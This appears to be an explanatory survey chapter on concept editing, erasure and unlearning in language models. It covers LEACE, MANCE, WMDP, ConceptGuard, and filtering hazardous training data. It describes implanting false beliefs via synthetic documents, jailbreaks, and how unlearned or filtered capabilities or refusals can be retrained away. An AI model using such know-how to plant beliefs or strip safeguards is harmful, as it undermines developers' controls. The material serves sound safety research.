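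Definitions can still be useful for concepts that depend on a rule people can change by decision. Anyone who hears that the voting age has dropped from 18 to 16 can work out who has gained a vote. A developer's written definition of violence is meant to work in the same way, so it is a reasonable target for an edit. But the model may not apply the definition, and the only way to find out is to check how it judges particular cases.

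### How far a change of definition should spread

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, connect editing with the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational person should revise their beliefs after learning something new. They cite the "web of beliefs" described by W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian, in which central beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones, though any belief can be overturned. A change near the centre should lead to many others, and often nobody can say which. For example, if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else.

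Redefining "publisher" raises the same difficulty. The edit could mean that English speakers now use the word for tall buildings, in which case Victoria University Press still prints books and only needs another label. It could also mean that the things we call publishers have turned out to be buildings, which would change beliefs about the press itself. Hase and colleagues point out that editing requests usually lack the conversation or evidence that would help a person interpret them. The high human scores in TAXI show that people can agree on an edit's consequences when the categories are familiar and the instruction is explicit, but TAXI covers only concrete categories.

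For facts, researchers can at least list some consequences. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use "ripple effects" to mean the further changes that an edit requires. If Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too, while his mother stays the same. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits with questions about logical consequences, combinations of facts, other names for the subject, and facts that should stay the same.

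*SUIT* (2025) reports scores on 100 of these edits, all about well-known subjects. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model correctly answered every question that used another name for the subject, but only 21% of those about logical consequences. It answered none that identified the subject through another entity, such as a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records after an edit to Prince's siblings. Some of the correct answers may simply be copied from the edit, since *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answer to 31.9% of the benchmark's test questions appears there word for word.

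Training on many varied documents spreads a change further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then asked for answers that depended on the fact indirectly, such as code for a smart oven or a bakery's maintenance budget. Edits made with AlphaEdit seldom affected these answers. A persuasive prompt did much better, but the model often abandoned the false fact when someone challenged it.

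Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treated a false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The resulting changes often spread and survived a challenge. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. Redefining "publisher" as a very tall building is probably one of these harder cases, while narrowing the meaning of "violence" seems more plausible, but the study tested facts and not redefinitions.

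### Rewriting "violence"

Research on editing offers little direct evidence about abstract concepts. Wang and colleagues say that ConceptEdit focuses on concrete concepts and leaves rules and emotions largely for later work. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements, but takes the key from the last token of the phrase that names the action. Such an edit can change the model's judgement of one action without changing what "wrong" means to the model.

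A developer who wants a model to adopt the attack definition of violence could combine the more promising approaches. The training documents would state the definition and apply it in a moderator's decisions, news reports and arguments about difficult cases. They would also explain that the word has a new sense, so that the model doesn't conclude that boxers no longer get hurt. The developer would then test the model on cases kept out of training. It should now classify an unfamiliar contact sport as nonviolent and an unfamiliar threat as violent, and its classification of a robbery should not change. If the model recites the condition about consent but still calls the sport violent, it has learned the new definition without changing its concept of violence.

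## Removing a labelled attribute from a model's internal representations

Researchers who study bias in language models use "concept erasure" in a more exact sense. They label each example, for instance with the gender of the person in a biography, and collect the vector, or representation, that the model computes for it. They consider the concept erased when no classifier of a specified type can predict the label from the edited vectors better than guessing. These methods need only vectors and labels, whereas methods such as PISCES start from words that indicate a concept.

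The aim is also different, since hiding the label "violent" from a program that reads the vectors doesn't stop a model from writing threats.

### From word embeddings to LEACE

This line of research began with stereotypes in word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found embeddings that paired "midwife" with "doctor" and "nurse" with "surgeon", much as they paired "she" with "he". They identified a gender direction and removed the component along it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", but not from words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". The edited embeddings produced less stereotyped analogies, though they still paired "hostess" with "bartender".

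A single direction found this way may not carry everything about gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the removal. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the label, then removes the part of each vector that the classifier uses:

$$x \;\to\; x - \frac{w^{\top}x}{w^{\top}w}\,w$$

Iterative nullspace projection trains a classifier to predict the attribute, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until a new classifier does little better than guessing. Each round removes at least one dimension and may remove useful information with it. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that removing a single direction, the difference between the two groups' average vectors, hid gender about as well as 35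 rounds of the iterative method.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why the averages matter so much. Write $X$ for the vector and $Y$ for the label. They proved that three statements are equivalent:

1. No linear classifier predicts $Y$ from $X$ with a lower average loss than the best constant guess.
2. The average vector is the same for every value of the label.
3. $\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y) = 0$, so no component of the vector rises or falls with the label on average.

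"Loss" here means any convex penalty for wrong predictions, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. With such a penalty, a linear classifier can't do better on a group than it would if every member had the group's average vector. If all the groups have the same average, the classifier can't do better than it would if it received that same vector every time.

Many edits make the covariance zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

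$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x - \bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average vector, and $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. $P$ keeps the directions that covary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a label with two values, write $s$ for the covariance between the vector and the label, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the vectors. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula becomes

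$$r(x) = x - \frac{s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \bar x)}{s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}s}\,s$$

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points, to which one can attach a story. Suppose the first number in each vector is 1 for outdoor scenes and −1 for indoor ones. The label is 1 for violent scenes and −1 for others, and the second number is the sum of the first number and the label:

| Scene | Label | Before | After |
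|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor, violent | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Outdoor, not violent | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Indoor, violent | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Indoor, not violent | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) |

The average vector before the edit is (0, 1) for violent scenes and (0, −1) for the rest, so $s = (0, 1)$. The formula gives $r(x) = (x_1, x_1)$, which replaces the second number with a copy of the first and makes both averages (0, 0). Setting the second number to zero would also hide the label, but the mean squared change would be 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

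### What a nonlinear classifier can still find

In that example the edit happens to defeat every classifier, because each remaining vector belongs to one violent scene and one nonviolent scene, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a single number records how loud a scene is, with silent threats at −2, riots at 2, and harmless scenes at −1 and 1. The violent and harmless scenes both average zero, so the covariance is zero and LEACE changes nothing. Yet the rule "violent if further than 1.5 from zero" classifies every scene correctly. Even a single cut-off at 1.5 gets three of the four right, which is consistent with the theorem because it concerns convex loss, not accuracy. The forms of a broad concept may lie on opposite sides of the harmless cases, so it could well be distributed this way.

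In real models, erasure often leaves behind information about the label. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested erasure on 39 pairs of language model and concept. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the label with accuracy that was, on average, 18.6 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common label.

The theorem also holds only for the data used to fit the edit. On new examples, the estimated averages will be slightly wrong, so a linear classifier may again do better than guessing.

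### Gender and occupation

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with the person's gender and profession. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance. Accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, which suggests that the edit did little damage. They also measured the gap between how often the profession classifier recognised men and women in the same profession, such as nursing. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158, although gender was still linearly erased.

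A small example helps to explain both the lost accuracy and the returning bias. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of women and men, all of them nurses or surgeons. Of the women 80% are nurses, and of the men 20%. A score of 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons records only occupation, yet it averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear erasure of gender requires these averages to match. One way to achieve this is to subtract 0.6 from every woman's score:

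| Person | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Female surgeon | 0 | −0.6 |
| Male surgeon | 0 | 0 |

Both averages are now 0.2, so the erasure meets its own criterion. But female nurses, the largest group of nurses, are much harder to distinguish from male surgeons, the largest group of surgeons. Anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can also tell their gender from the score, which was impossible before the edit.

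He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If gender and occupation are associated, a linearly erased representation can't contain a linear score that separates the occupations and has the same average for both genders within each occupation. Their starting point is a decomposition of the covariance that LEACE removes:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y) = C_{\text{within}} + n(1-n)\,(f_N - f_S)\,(m_N - m_S)$$

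Here $C_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance between vector and gender inside each occupation, averaged over the two occupations and weighted by their size, and $n$ is the share of nurses. For nurses ($N$) and surgeons ($S$), $f$ is the share of women and $m$ is the average vector. In the example, the unedited score has no covariance with gender within either occupation, so only the last term remains, which is 0.25 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.15. LEACE has to remove this covariance, even though it reflects only occupation.

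*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes adding a constraint that preserves the covariance with occupation, but gender then stays visible within at least one occupation, so the conflict remains. The LEACE variant from He et al. instead removes only the covariance with gender inside each occupation and leaves the part that is due to occupation.

They tested the idea on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the private attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, attackers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The variant recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and revealed about as much as LEACE did about tubes within each diagnosis.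 However, it requires labels for both the diagnosis and the tube, and someone has to decide that whatever the diagnosis reveals about tubes is acceptable.

### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

The strictest criterion requires the edited vector to be statistically independent of the label, so that no classifier could predict the label from it better than chance. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much information the edited vector can keep, which is the information left in the original vector once the label is known. If a vector takes eight equally likely values, four for women and four for men, it holds three bits. One of these is gender, so at most two can remain. Pairing each woman's value with a man's and giving each pair a single new value keeps both.

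Finding such a pairing in a real model is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can do it for a general nonlinear adversary without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The representation could even contain the label in encrypted form. Protection against one kind of nonlinear classifier may fail against another. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found this for gender.

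In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together. An encoder turns each vector into an erased version, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original from the erased version and the label. A penalty discourages any dependence between the erased version and the label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the erased version is fully independent of the label, the erased version provably keeps everything except the label. Training isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions, and the proof assumes that the rest of the information is independent of the label. Occupation, for example, isn't independent of gender, so erasing gender completely means losing some information about occupation. In simulations, small departures from the independence assumption did correspondingly little harm.

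MANCE, from July 2026, comes with no such proof but has had the broadest test. Avitan and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the vectors a model produces from natural inputs occupy only a small, structured region of the available space. An edit that leaves this region may damage concepts that nobody thought to protect, so MANCE keeps each edit close to it:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the label, and find the direction in which changing a vector affects the prediction most.
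2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and the main directions in which those neighbours differ.
3. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies along the neighbours' directions, giving more weight to those in which they differ most. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it $u$.
4. Reduce the vector's component along $u$:

$$x \;\to\; x - \lambda\,(u^{\top}x)\,u, \qquad \lambda = \min\left(\lambda_{\max},\ \frac{\varepsilon\, r}{|u^{\top}x|}\right)$$

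Here $r$ is the average distance to the neighbours, $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of that distance the vector may move, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is a general cap on $\lambda$. If $r$ is 10, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the component is 5, the vector may move by 1, so $\lambda$ is 0.2 if the cap is higher than that. The procedure repeats these steps and retrains the network every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can expose others.

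The 119 test settings included 39 for language models (13 models, each tested on sycophancy, gender and safety) and 80 for faces (40 attributes, each tested with two sets of attributes to preserve). The table covers the language settings, with each method allowed to lower accuracy on the preserved concept by at most three percentage points. MANCE++ applies LEACE and a second linear correction before MANCE.

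| Method | Average accuracy above guessing | Settings reduced to chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 13.8 points | 7 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 points | 13 |
| MANCE++ without the neighbour constraint | 9.8 points | 11 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 32 |

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, which removes nonlinear dependence gradually to show how much useful information is lost at each stage. The averages exclude settings in which a method exceeded the three-point limit. This happened twice with MANCE++ and nine times without the neighbour constraint, so the constraint seems to account for much of the improvement.

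Gender was again the hard case, with profession as the concept to preserve. MANCE++ reduced accuracy at predicting gender to chance in 3 of the 13 models when accuracy on profession was allowed to fall by at most one point, and in 12 when the limit was five points. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage with only one kind of small network, so a stronger classifier might still detect the erased concept. They also measured damage only on the concepts they chose to check.

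### Harmfulness as a label

Gender labels are fairly settled, but whether a request is harmful depends on its purpose, and harmful and harmless requests often share their subject and most of their words. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, argue that harmful concepts can be erased without loss when they are linearly separable from harmless ones, but not in the general nonlinear case. The second claim can't hold for every nonlinear label, because in the loudness example, replacing the number with zero would hide violence completely and leave any unrelated numbers intact. The difficulty arises when the same features encode both the harm and something worth keeping.

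COCA, a method from Yang and colleagues, changes the model before any concept is erased. They rewrite the training data so that each response begins by naming the potentially unsafe concept in the request and reasoning about how to respond. A model trained this way might note that a question about mixing cleaning products concerns toxic gas, and that the user wants to avoid making it. The training is meant to simplify the boundary between harmful and harmless representations, so that a linear method can then perform the erasure. Yang and colleagues report that far fewer jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) succeeded, including kinds absent from training, and that the model maintained its performance on mathematics and coding.

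COCA makes harmfulness easier to locate partly by teaching the model a particular definition of it. If the rewritten examples treat every question about toxic gas as unsafe, the model will learn a clear but misplaced boundary between safe and unsafe questions, and a linear eraser will remove exactly that mistaken distinction.

### The labels as the definition

All these methods treat the labels as correct, but some labelling errors matter less than others. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of examples in each of two groups, the covariance between the representations and the labels shrinks to 80% of its size but keeps its direction. LEACE uses only the direction, so with enough data it makes the same edit as it would with correct labels.

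Systematic errors are far worse, because they can leave the concept detectable after erasure. Suppose a vector's two numbers record blood and threat, and the data consist of a bloody fight at (1, 0), an armed threat at (0, 1) and two harmless scenes at (0, 0). The annotators equate violence with bloodshed, so they label only the fight as violent. The average vectors are then (1, 0) for "violent" and (0, ⅓) for the rest, and LEACE removes the direction of their difference, (1, −⅓). This in effect reduces each vector to one number, the blood value plus three times the threat value, which is 1 for the fight, 3 for the threat and 0 for the harmless scenes. The groups as labelled both average 1, so the erasure is perfect by the theorem, but a linear cut-off at 0.5 still separates both violent scenes from both harmless ones.

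A test that uses the same labels would not reveal this failure, so the validity of the labels matters as much here as in any other evaluation. Sometimes the labels come from another model. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from language models, they used tags from a program called spaCy, so a "noun" was any word that spaCy had tagged as one.

Labelling also forces a decision on every borderline case. An annotator who can't say whether a boxing match is violent still has to enter a 1 or a 0, and the covariance does not reflect that doubt. The injury and attack definitions disagree on all five pictures used earlier to compare them. LEACE would still make the same edit for both definitions if the data contained only those five pictures, because swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the covariance. Once the data include landscapes and birthday parties, which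 neither definition counts as violent, the two edits will generally differ. Both would satisfy the theorem exactly, and the choice between them would still rest with whoever wrote the labelling instructions.

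## Removing harmful uses while keeping harmless ones

Some concepts should be removed only in part. A developer who wants a language model to stop helping people break into computers usually still wants it to help people secure them, and the two tasks require much of the same knowledge. Such knowledge is called dual-use. Pathogen biology is another example, since anyone designing a vaccine has to know how the virus enters a cell. Developers can separate harmful from harmless uses by topic, removing the most dangerous parts of a subject, or by purpose, keeping every topic but stopping the model from helping with harmful requests.

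### Multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for danger

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, separates harmful knowledge from harmless knowledge by topic. The version that Li and colleagues published in 2024 has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. They wanted to measure whether a model knew enough to help build a weapon, but publishing questions about exactly that would have helped attackers. They therefore sorted knowledge into three levels. In biology, basic facts about the cell are harmless, expert virology is in the middle, and instructions for making smallpox are too dangerous to publish. Experts wrote the questions about the middle level, on topics that lead up to the most dangerous knowledge, border on it or form part of it. They expected that a model without the middle level would lack the top level too.

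Much of the useful science is also in the middle level. Li and colleagues mostly chose offensive topics and avoided defensive ones, such as biosafety procedures. But they included how to engineer viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. They acknowledge that this has significant benefits for gene therapy, but believe that wide public access to the information would bring little value and could do harm. A gene therapy researcher might well disagree. For chemistry, they wrote questions but didn't try to remove the knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

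They checked the theory with 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after it was edited with RMU, which disrupts a model's activations on the forget set. This is good evidence that the theory holds for biology, but they didn't run this check for computer security.

WMDP tests only what multiple-choice questions can capture. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. The biology forget set consisted of the research papers behind the questions, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model has lost knowledge of hazardous biology from other sources. WMDP also has no questions about harmless uses of the same knowledge. Li and colleagues relied mainly on MMLU, the general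 exam, to see what survived an edit. Researchers still use this set-up. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) takes its forget set from WMDP, uses Wikipedia articles as the retain set and measures the remaining knowledge with MMLU.

### Safe questions close to the hazardous ones

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model can lose much of its knowledge of one subject with little change in its overall score. If every subject counted equally, a drop of 51 percentage points in virology alone would lower the overall score by only 0.9 points.

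In August 2026, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya introduced "boundary questions" in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. These are safe questions close in subject to the hazardous ones. They had GPT-5.2 divide WMDP's biology questions into 25 categories and its computer security questions into another 25, then write four boundary questions for each category, or 100 per field. They told it to match the technical depth of the originals but to keep to matters such as how molecules work, how pathogens evolve and how software flaws arise, without giving laboratory protocols or working attack code.

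The biology results for Zephyr-7B before and after RMU show how much the general exam had missed. Guessing would score 25% on each test:

| Test | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 65.9% | 31.7% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| MMLU, high school and college biology | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| Safe boundary biology | 98% | 47% |

RMU barely distinguished between hazardous biology questions and safe questions on related topics. The model's score above the 25% expected from guessing fell by about 84% on the hazardous questions and 70% on the safe ones. But its score on the biology part of MMLU fell by less than three points, because school and college biology is very different from expert virology.

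The other methods had the same difficulty. SimNPO, which trains a model to make the forget set's text less likely, left scores of 67% on the safe biology questions and 45.6% on the hazardous ones. ELM, which trains a model to answer like a novice, removed more hazardous biology knowledge than RMU but left a score of only 28% on the safe questions. In computer security, ELM lowered Llama 3 8B's score on the safe questions from 97% to 38%, while its MMLU score fell by about six points.

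These questions have weaknesses. A human expert checked the ones on computer security and found them relevant, correct and safe. Only language models judged the biology questions, including GPT-5.2, which had written them, because checking them would have taken too much of specialists' time. The boundary questions are also probably easier than intended, since the unedited models answered nearly all of them correctly but only about two thirds of WMDP's biology questions. These weaknesses don't explain why the same model should lose half its marks after an edit, and neither does chance, which would typically move a score on 100 questions by about five points.

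However, nobody had adjusted the methods to protect this knowledge. Diamant and colleagues either used edited models that others had released or chose settings based on WMDP and MMLU scores.

### The same concept for different purposes

*ConceptGuard*, also from August 2026, separates harmful from harmless uses of a concept by their purpose. Its 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples cover 68 concepts. To build it, Kale and Harris started with a public collection of harmful prompts, each with an unsafe reply from GPT-3.5, and had GPT-5 name the general capability behind each prompt. GPT-5 would name "computer networks" for a prompt about getting past a firewall, for example.

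Two graduate students, one in computer science and one in cybersecurity, then checked about 1,000 of these names. They accepted a concept as dual-use if it was a general capability with plausible harmful and harmless uses, and rejected it if it was inherently harmful or too narrow. They could also mark it as unclear and discuss it. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They discarded cases that stayed unclear, merged narrow concepts into wider ones, and dropped groups that were tiny or disputed. This reduced 6,732 harmful examples to 2,583. Cybersecurity is the largest concept, with 302 examples, followed by social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), with 219.

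GPT-5 wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful example. For instance, it paired a request for a script that steals user data with a question about protecting user data on a network. Harmful and harmless prompts like these are easy to tell apart, and the annotators removed the unclear cases, where a model would most need a good definition.

Kale and Harris first trained each model on both halves of the data, so that it had harmful replies to lose, and then applied four unlearning methods. GPT-5.4 scored the replies to harmful requests for harmfulness and the replies to harmless requests for helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The benchmark's main measure is the difference:

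$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness} - \text{harmfulness}$$

A model that refuses everything scores about 0, and so does one that helps everyone equally. Llama-3.1-8B had these scores:

| Version of the model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
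| Then SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless half and refusals | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the harmful examples, brought harmfulness back to its original level but removed most of the helpfulness. UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own predictions with the harmful words made less likely, kept more of the helpfulness but also more of the harmfulness. RMU did best, with a helpfulness of 0.52 and a harmfulness of 0.21. That gap of 0.31 is half the gap for the model trained on only harmless examples.

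The model that scored 0.62 started from a version that already refused most harmful requests, and nobody then taught it to comply. Its score shows that a model can help with one use of a concept and not the other, but not that any method can separate the two once a model has learned both. Training on refusals also beat every unlearning method, but Kale and Harris don't recommend it on this evidence, because they didn't test whether the harmful capability had gone.

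Which concepts separated well depended more on the model than on the method. On Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the three best-separated concepts under all four methods, and automation was among the worst three. On the smallest Qwen model, automation was among the best three under three of the methods, while robotics and surveillance were always among the worst. A developer therefore can't assume that a concept that separates well in one model will do so in another. The method still affected how well concepts separated overall. RMU's separation also grew with the size of the Qwen model, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion.

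Kale and Harris list several limitations of the benchmark. It excludes inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it covers fraud and disinformation but not catastrophic weapons. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful replies and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a method might separate them by style. The harmless examples lean towards defence and education, and may sometimes contrast attack with defence instead of two uses of one skill. The scores partly measure memorisation because the test requests came from the training replies.

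### Protecting the directions that harmless tasks use

In October 2026, Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent damage to harmless uses by restricting where an edit can act. The idea resembles AlphaEdit's, which protects the directions that a sample of Wikipedia facts uses. Ronchetti protects the directions used by harmless requests about the dangerous subject itself:

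1. Run harmless requests from ConceptGuard through the model and record the activations $h$ that enter a chosen layer.
2. Find the main directions of these activations, keeping enough of them to account for 95% of the activations' squared length. Put these directions in the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Train a change $\Delta W$ to the layer's weights that makes texts about cyberattacks less likely, but remove the protected directions from its input:

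$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

If an activation lies entirely in the protected directions, the bracket turns it into zero and the layer treats it as before. Suppose harmless requests use only the direction $(1, 0)$ and a harmful request produces $(0.8, 0.6)$. The bracket leaves $(0, 0.6)$, so the edit's effect can depend on the 0.6 but not on the 0.8, which lies in the direction that both kinds of request use. A harmful ability that depends on this shared direction therefore survives the edit.

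There seems to be plenty of room for such an edit. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, the last quarter of each model, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. But empty room is useful only if the hazardous knowledge is in it, and the results suggest that most of it is not. "Separation" in this table means the share of harmless requests that the model complied with minus the share of harmful ones, so the numbers aren't comparable with ConceptGuard's own:

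| Model | Separation | Hazardous computer security (WMDP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.77 → 0.96 | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.01 → 0.00 | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 0.22 → 0.33 | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen complied with 22.5% of harmful requests before the edit and 3.9% afterwards, but it could still answer almost as many hazardous questions. SmolLM3 rarely refused requests before the edit and still rarely did afterwards. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse and leaves the facts in place. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost even more general knowledge.

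All four models still complied with nearly every harmless request, which Ronchetti reports as "boundary accuracy". But this measure counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the reply is wrong. A model that had lost all its knowledge of virology could still score 100%, so questions like Diamant and colleagues' would be a better check. Ronchetti also didn't compare the method with RMU or any other published unlearning method.

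### Leaving the material out of training

Separating two uses is hard once a model has learned both, so a developer might prefer never to teach the harmful one. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes how to filter training data for this purpose. The filter selects documents that contain terms from a list of suspicious terms, then uses a classifier to determine which of them to remove. Its target was "biothreat proxy knowledge", a stand-in for dangerous biology much as WMDP is. A developer who filters data therefore still has to define what to remove, but has to do so before training, and mistakes made at that stage are harder to correct.

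*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, because developers care more about what users can get from a model than about the knowledge it contains. The paper still describes filtering as the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak. Its experiments suggest that a developer could train the filtered content back in at reasonable cost, for example for trusted users, while the same retraining would be quite expensive for an attacker.

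Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied the idea to a leading model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an article for The Next Web, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model's weights in the autumn. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they prevented only about a sixth of the 57-percentage-point improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

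One possible reason is that K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. Another is that the remaining training made it an excellent programmer, and finding flaws takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit them or fix them. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. The published scores can't show how much each reason contributed.

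Either way, the released model is good at cyberattacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The filtered model was the first with downloadable weights to do about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which the institute uses to represent the best closed models of June 2026.

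### Whether a model can work out what it has lost

The Kimi result fits a general argument against removing dual-use knowledge. If a model knows two facts that together imply a dangerous conclusion, deleting the conclusion achieves little, because a model that can reason will derive it again. In computer security, one fact might be that a program copies a user's input into a fixed space in memory without checking its length, and the other might be how computers arrange data in memory. Programmers need both facts to write safe code, but anyone who knows them can work out that a long input will overwrite the data stored after that space, which is the basis of a buffer overflow attack.

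The developer then has three bad options. Removing A or B takes away something harmless and useful. Weakening the model's ability to draw conclusions damages it for every purpose. The developer could instead teach the model to reason normally except when A and B would lead to C, but neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so the exception is likely to be shallow and easy to bypass. The problem grows with the number of routes to C. If C follows from A and B, and separately from D and E, the developer has to break both routes and lose at least two harmless facts.

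*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that even after a developer filters every harmful document out of the training data, the remaining safe data can support the harmful task.

Removal can be worthwhile without making harm impossible, as long as it makes harm much harder. A model may still be able to derive what was removed, but any step in the derivation can fail. If the derivation takes ten steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it will reach the conclusion only about 35% of the time. This protection shrinks as models improve. At 99% accuracy per step, the model would succeed about 90% of the time.

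A stronger form of the reply is that much dangerous knowledge can't be derived at all. A model can't deduce from a biology textbook which conditions worked in a particular experiment, because somebody had to find that out in a laboratory. In computer security, by contrast, a model can often test a guess by running code. This suggests that removal is more likely to work for pathogen biology than for hacking, although a user can still paste a missing fact into the prompt.

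There is some evidence that removal can make knowledge much harder to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a model's training data and, between ordinary training steps, also trained the model to predict such text badly. At one billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model on medical papers then took over 20 times as much additional training text as it did after filtering alone. But they treated all medical knowledge as unwanted, so the experiment leaves open whether a developer could get the same protection while keeping the harmless part of medicine.

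Developers can also set different boundaries for different users. Li and colleagues suggest serving the edited model to the public and the full one to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a way to get both models from one training run, by confining the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer can delete. In either case, someone has to verify approved users' identities and intentions.

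*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same overlap between harmful and harmless knowledge. Its method keeps the hazardous sentences in the training text but puts a special marker in front of each, then uses the marked knowledge to train the model to refuse. The paper reports that refusals became more precise as the model retained more of the hazardous knowledge. This is plausible, since a model without any information about a danger will have trouble recognising requests for it. The approach suits a company that runs the model on its own computers, but once the weights are public, anyone can try to train the refusals away.

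## Testing whether the concept is gone

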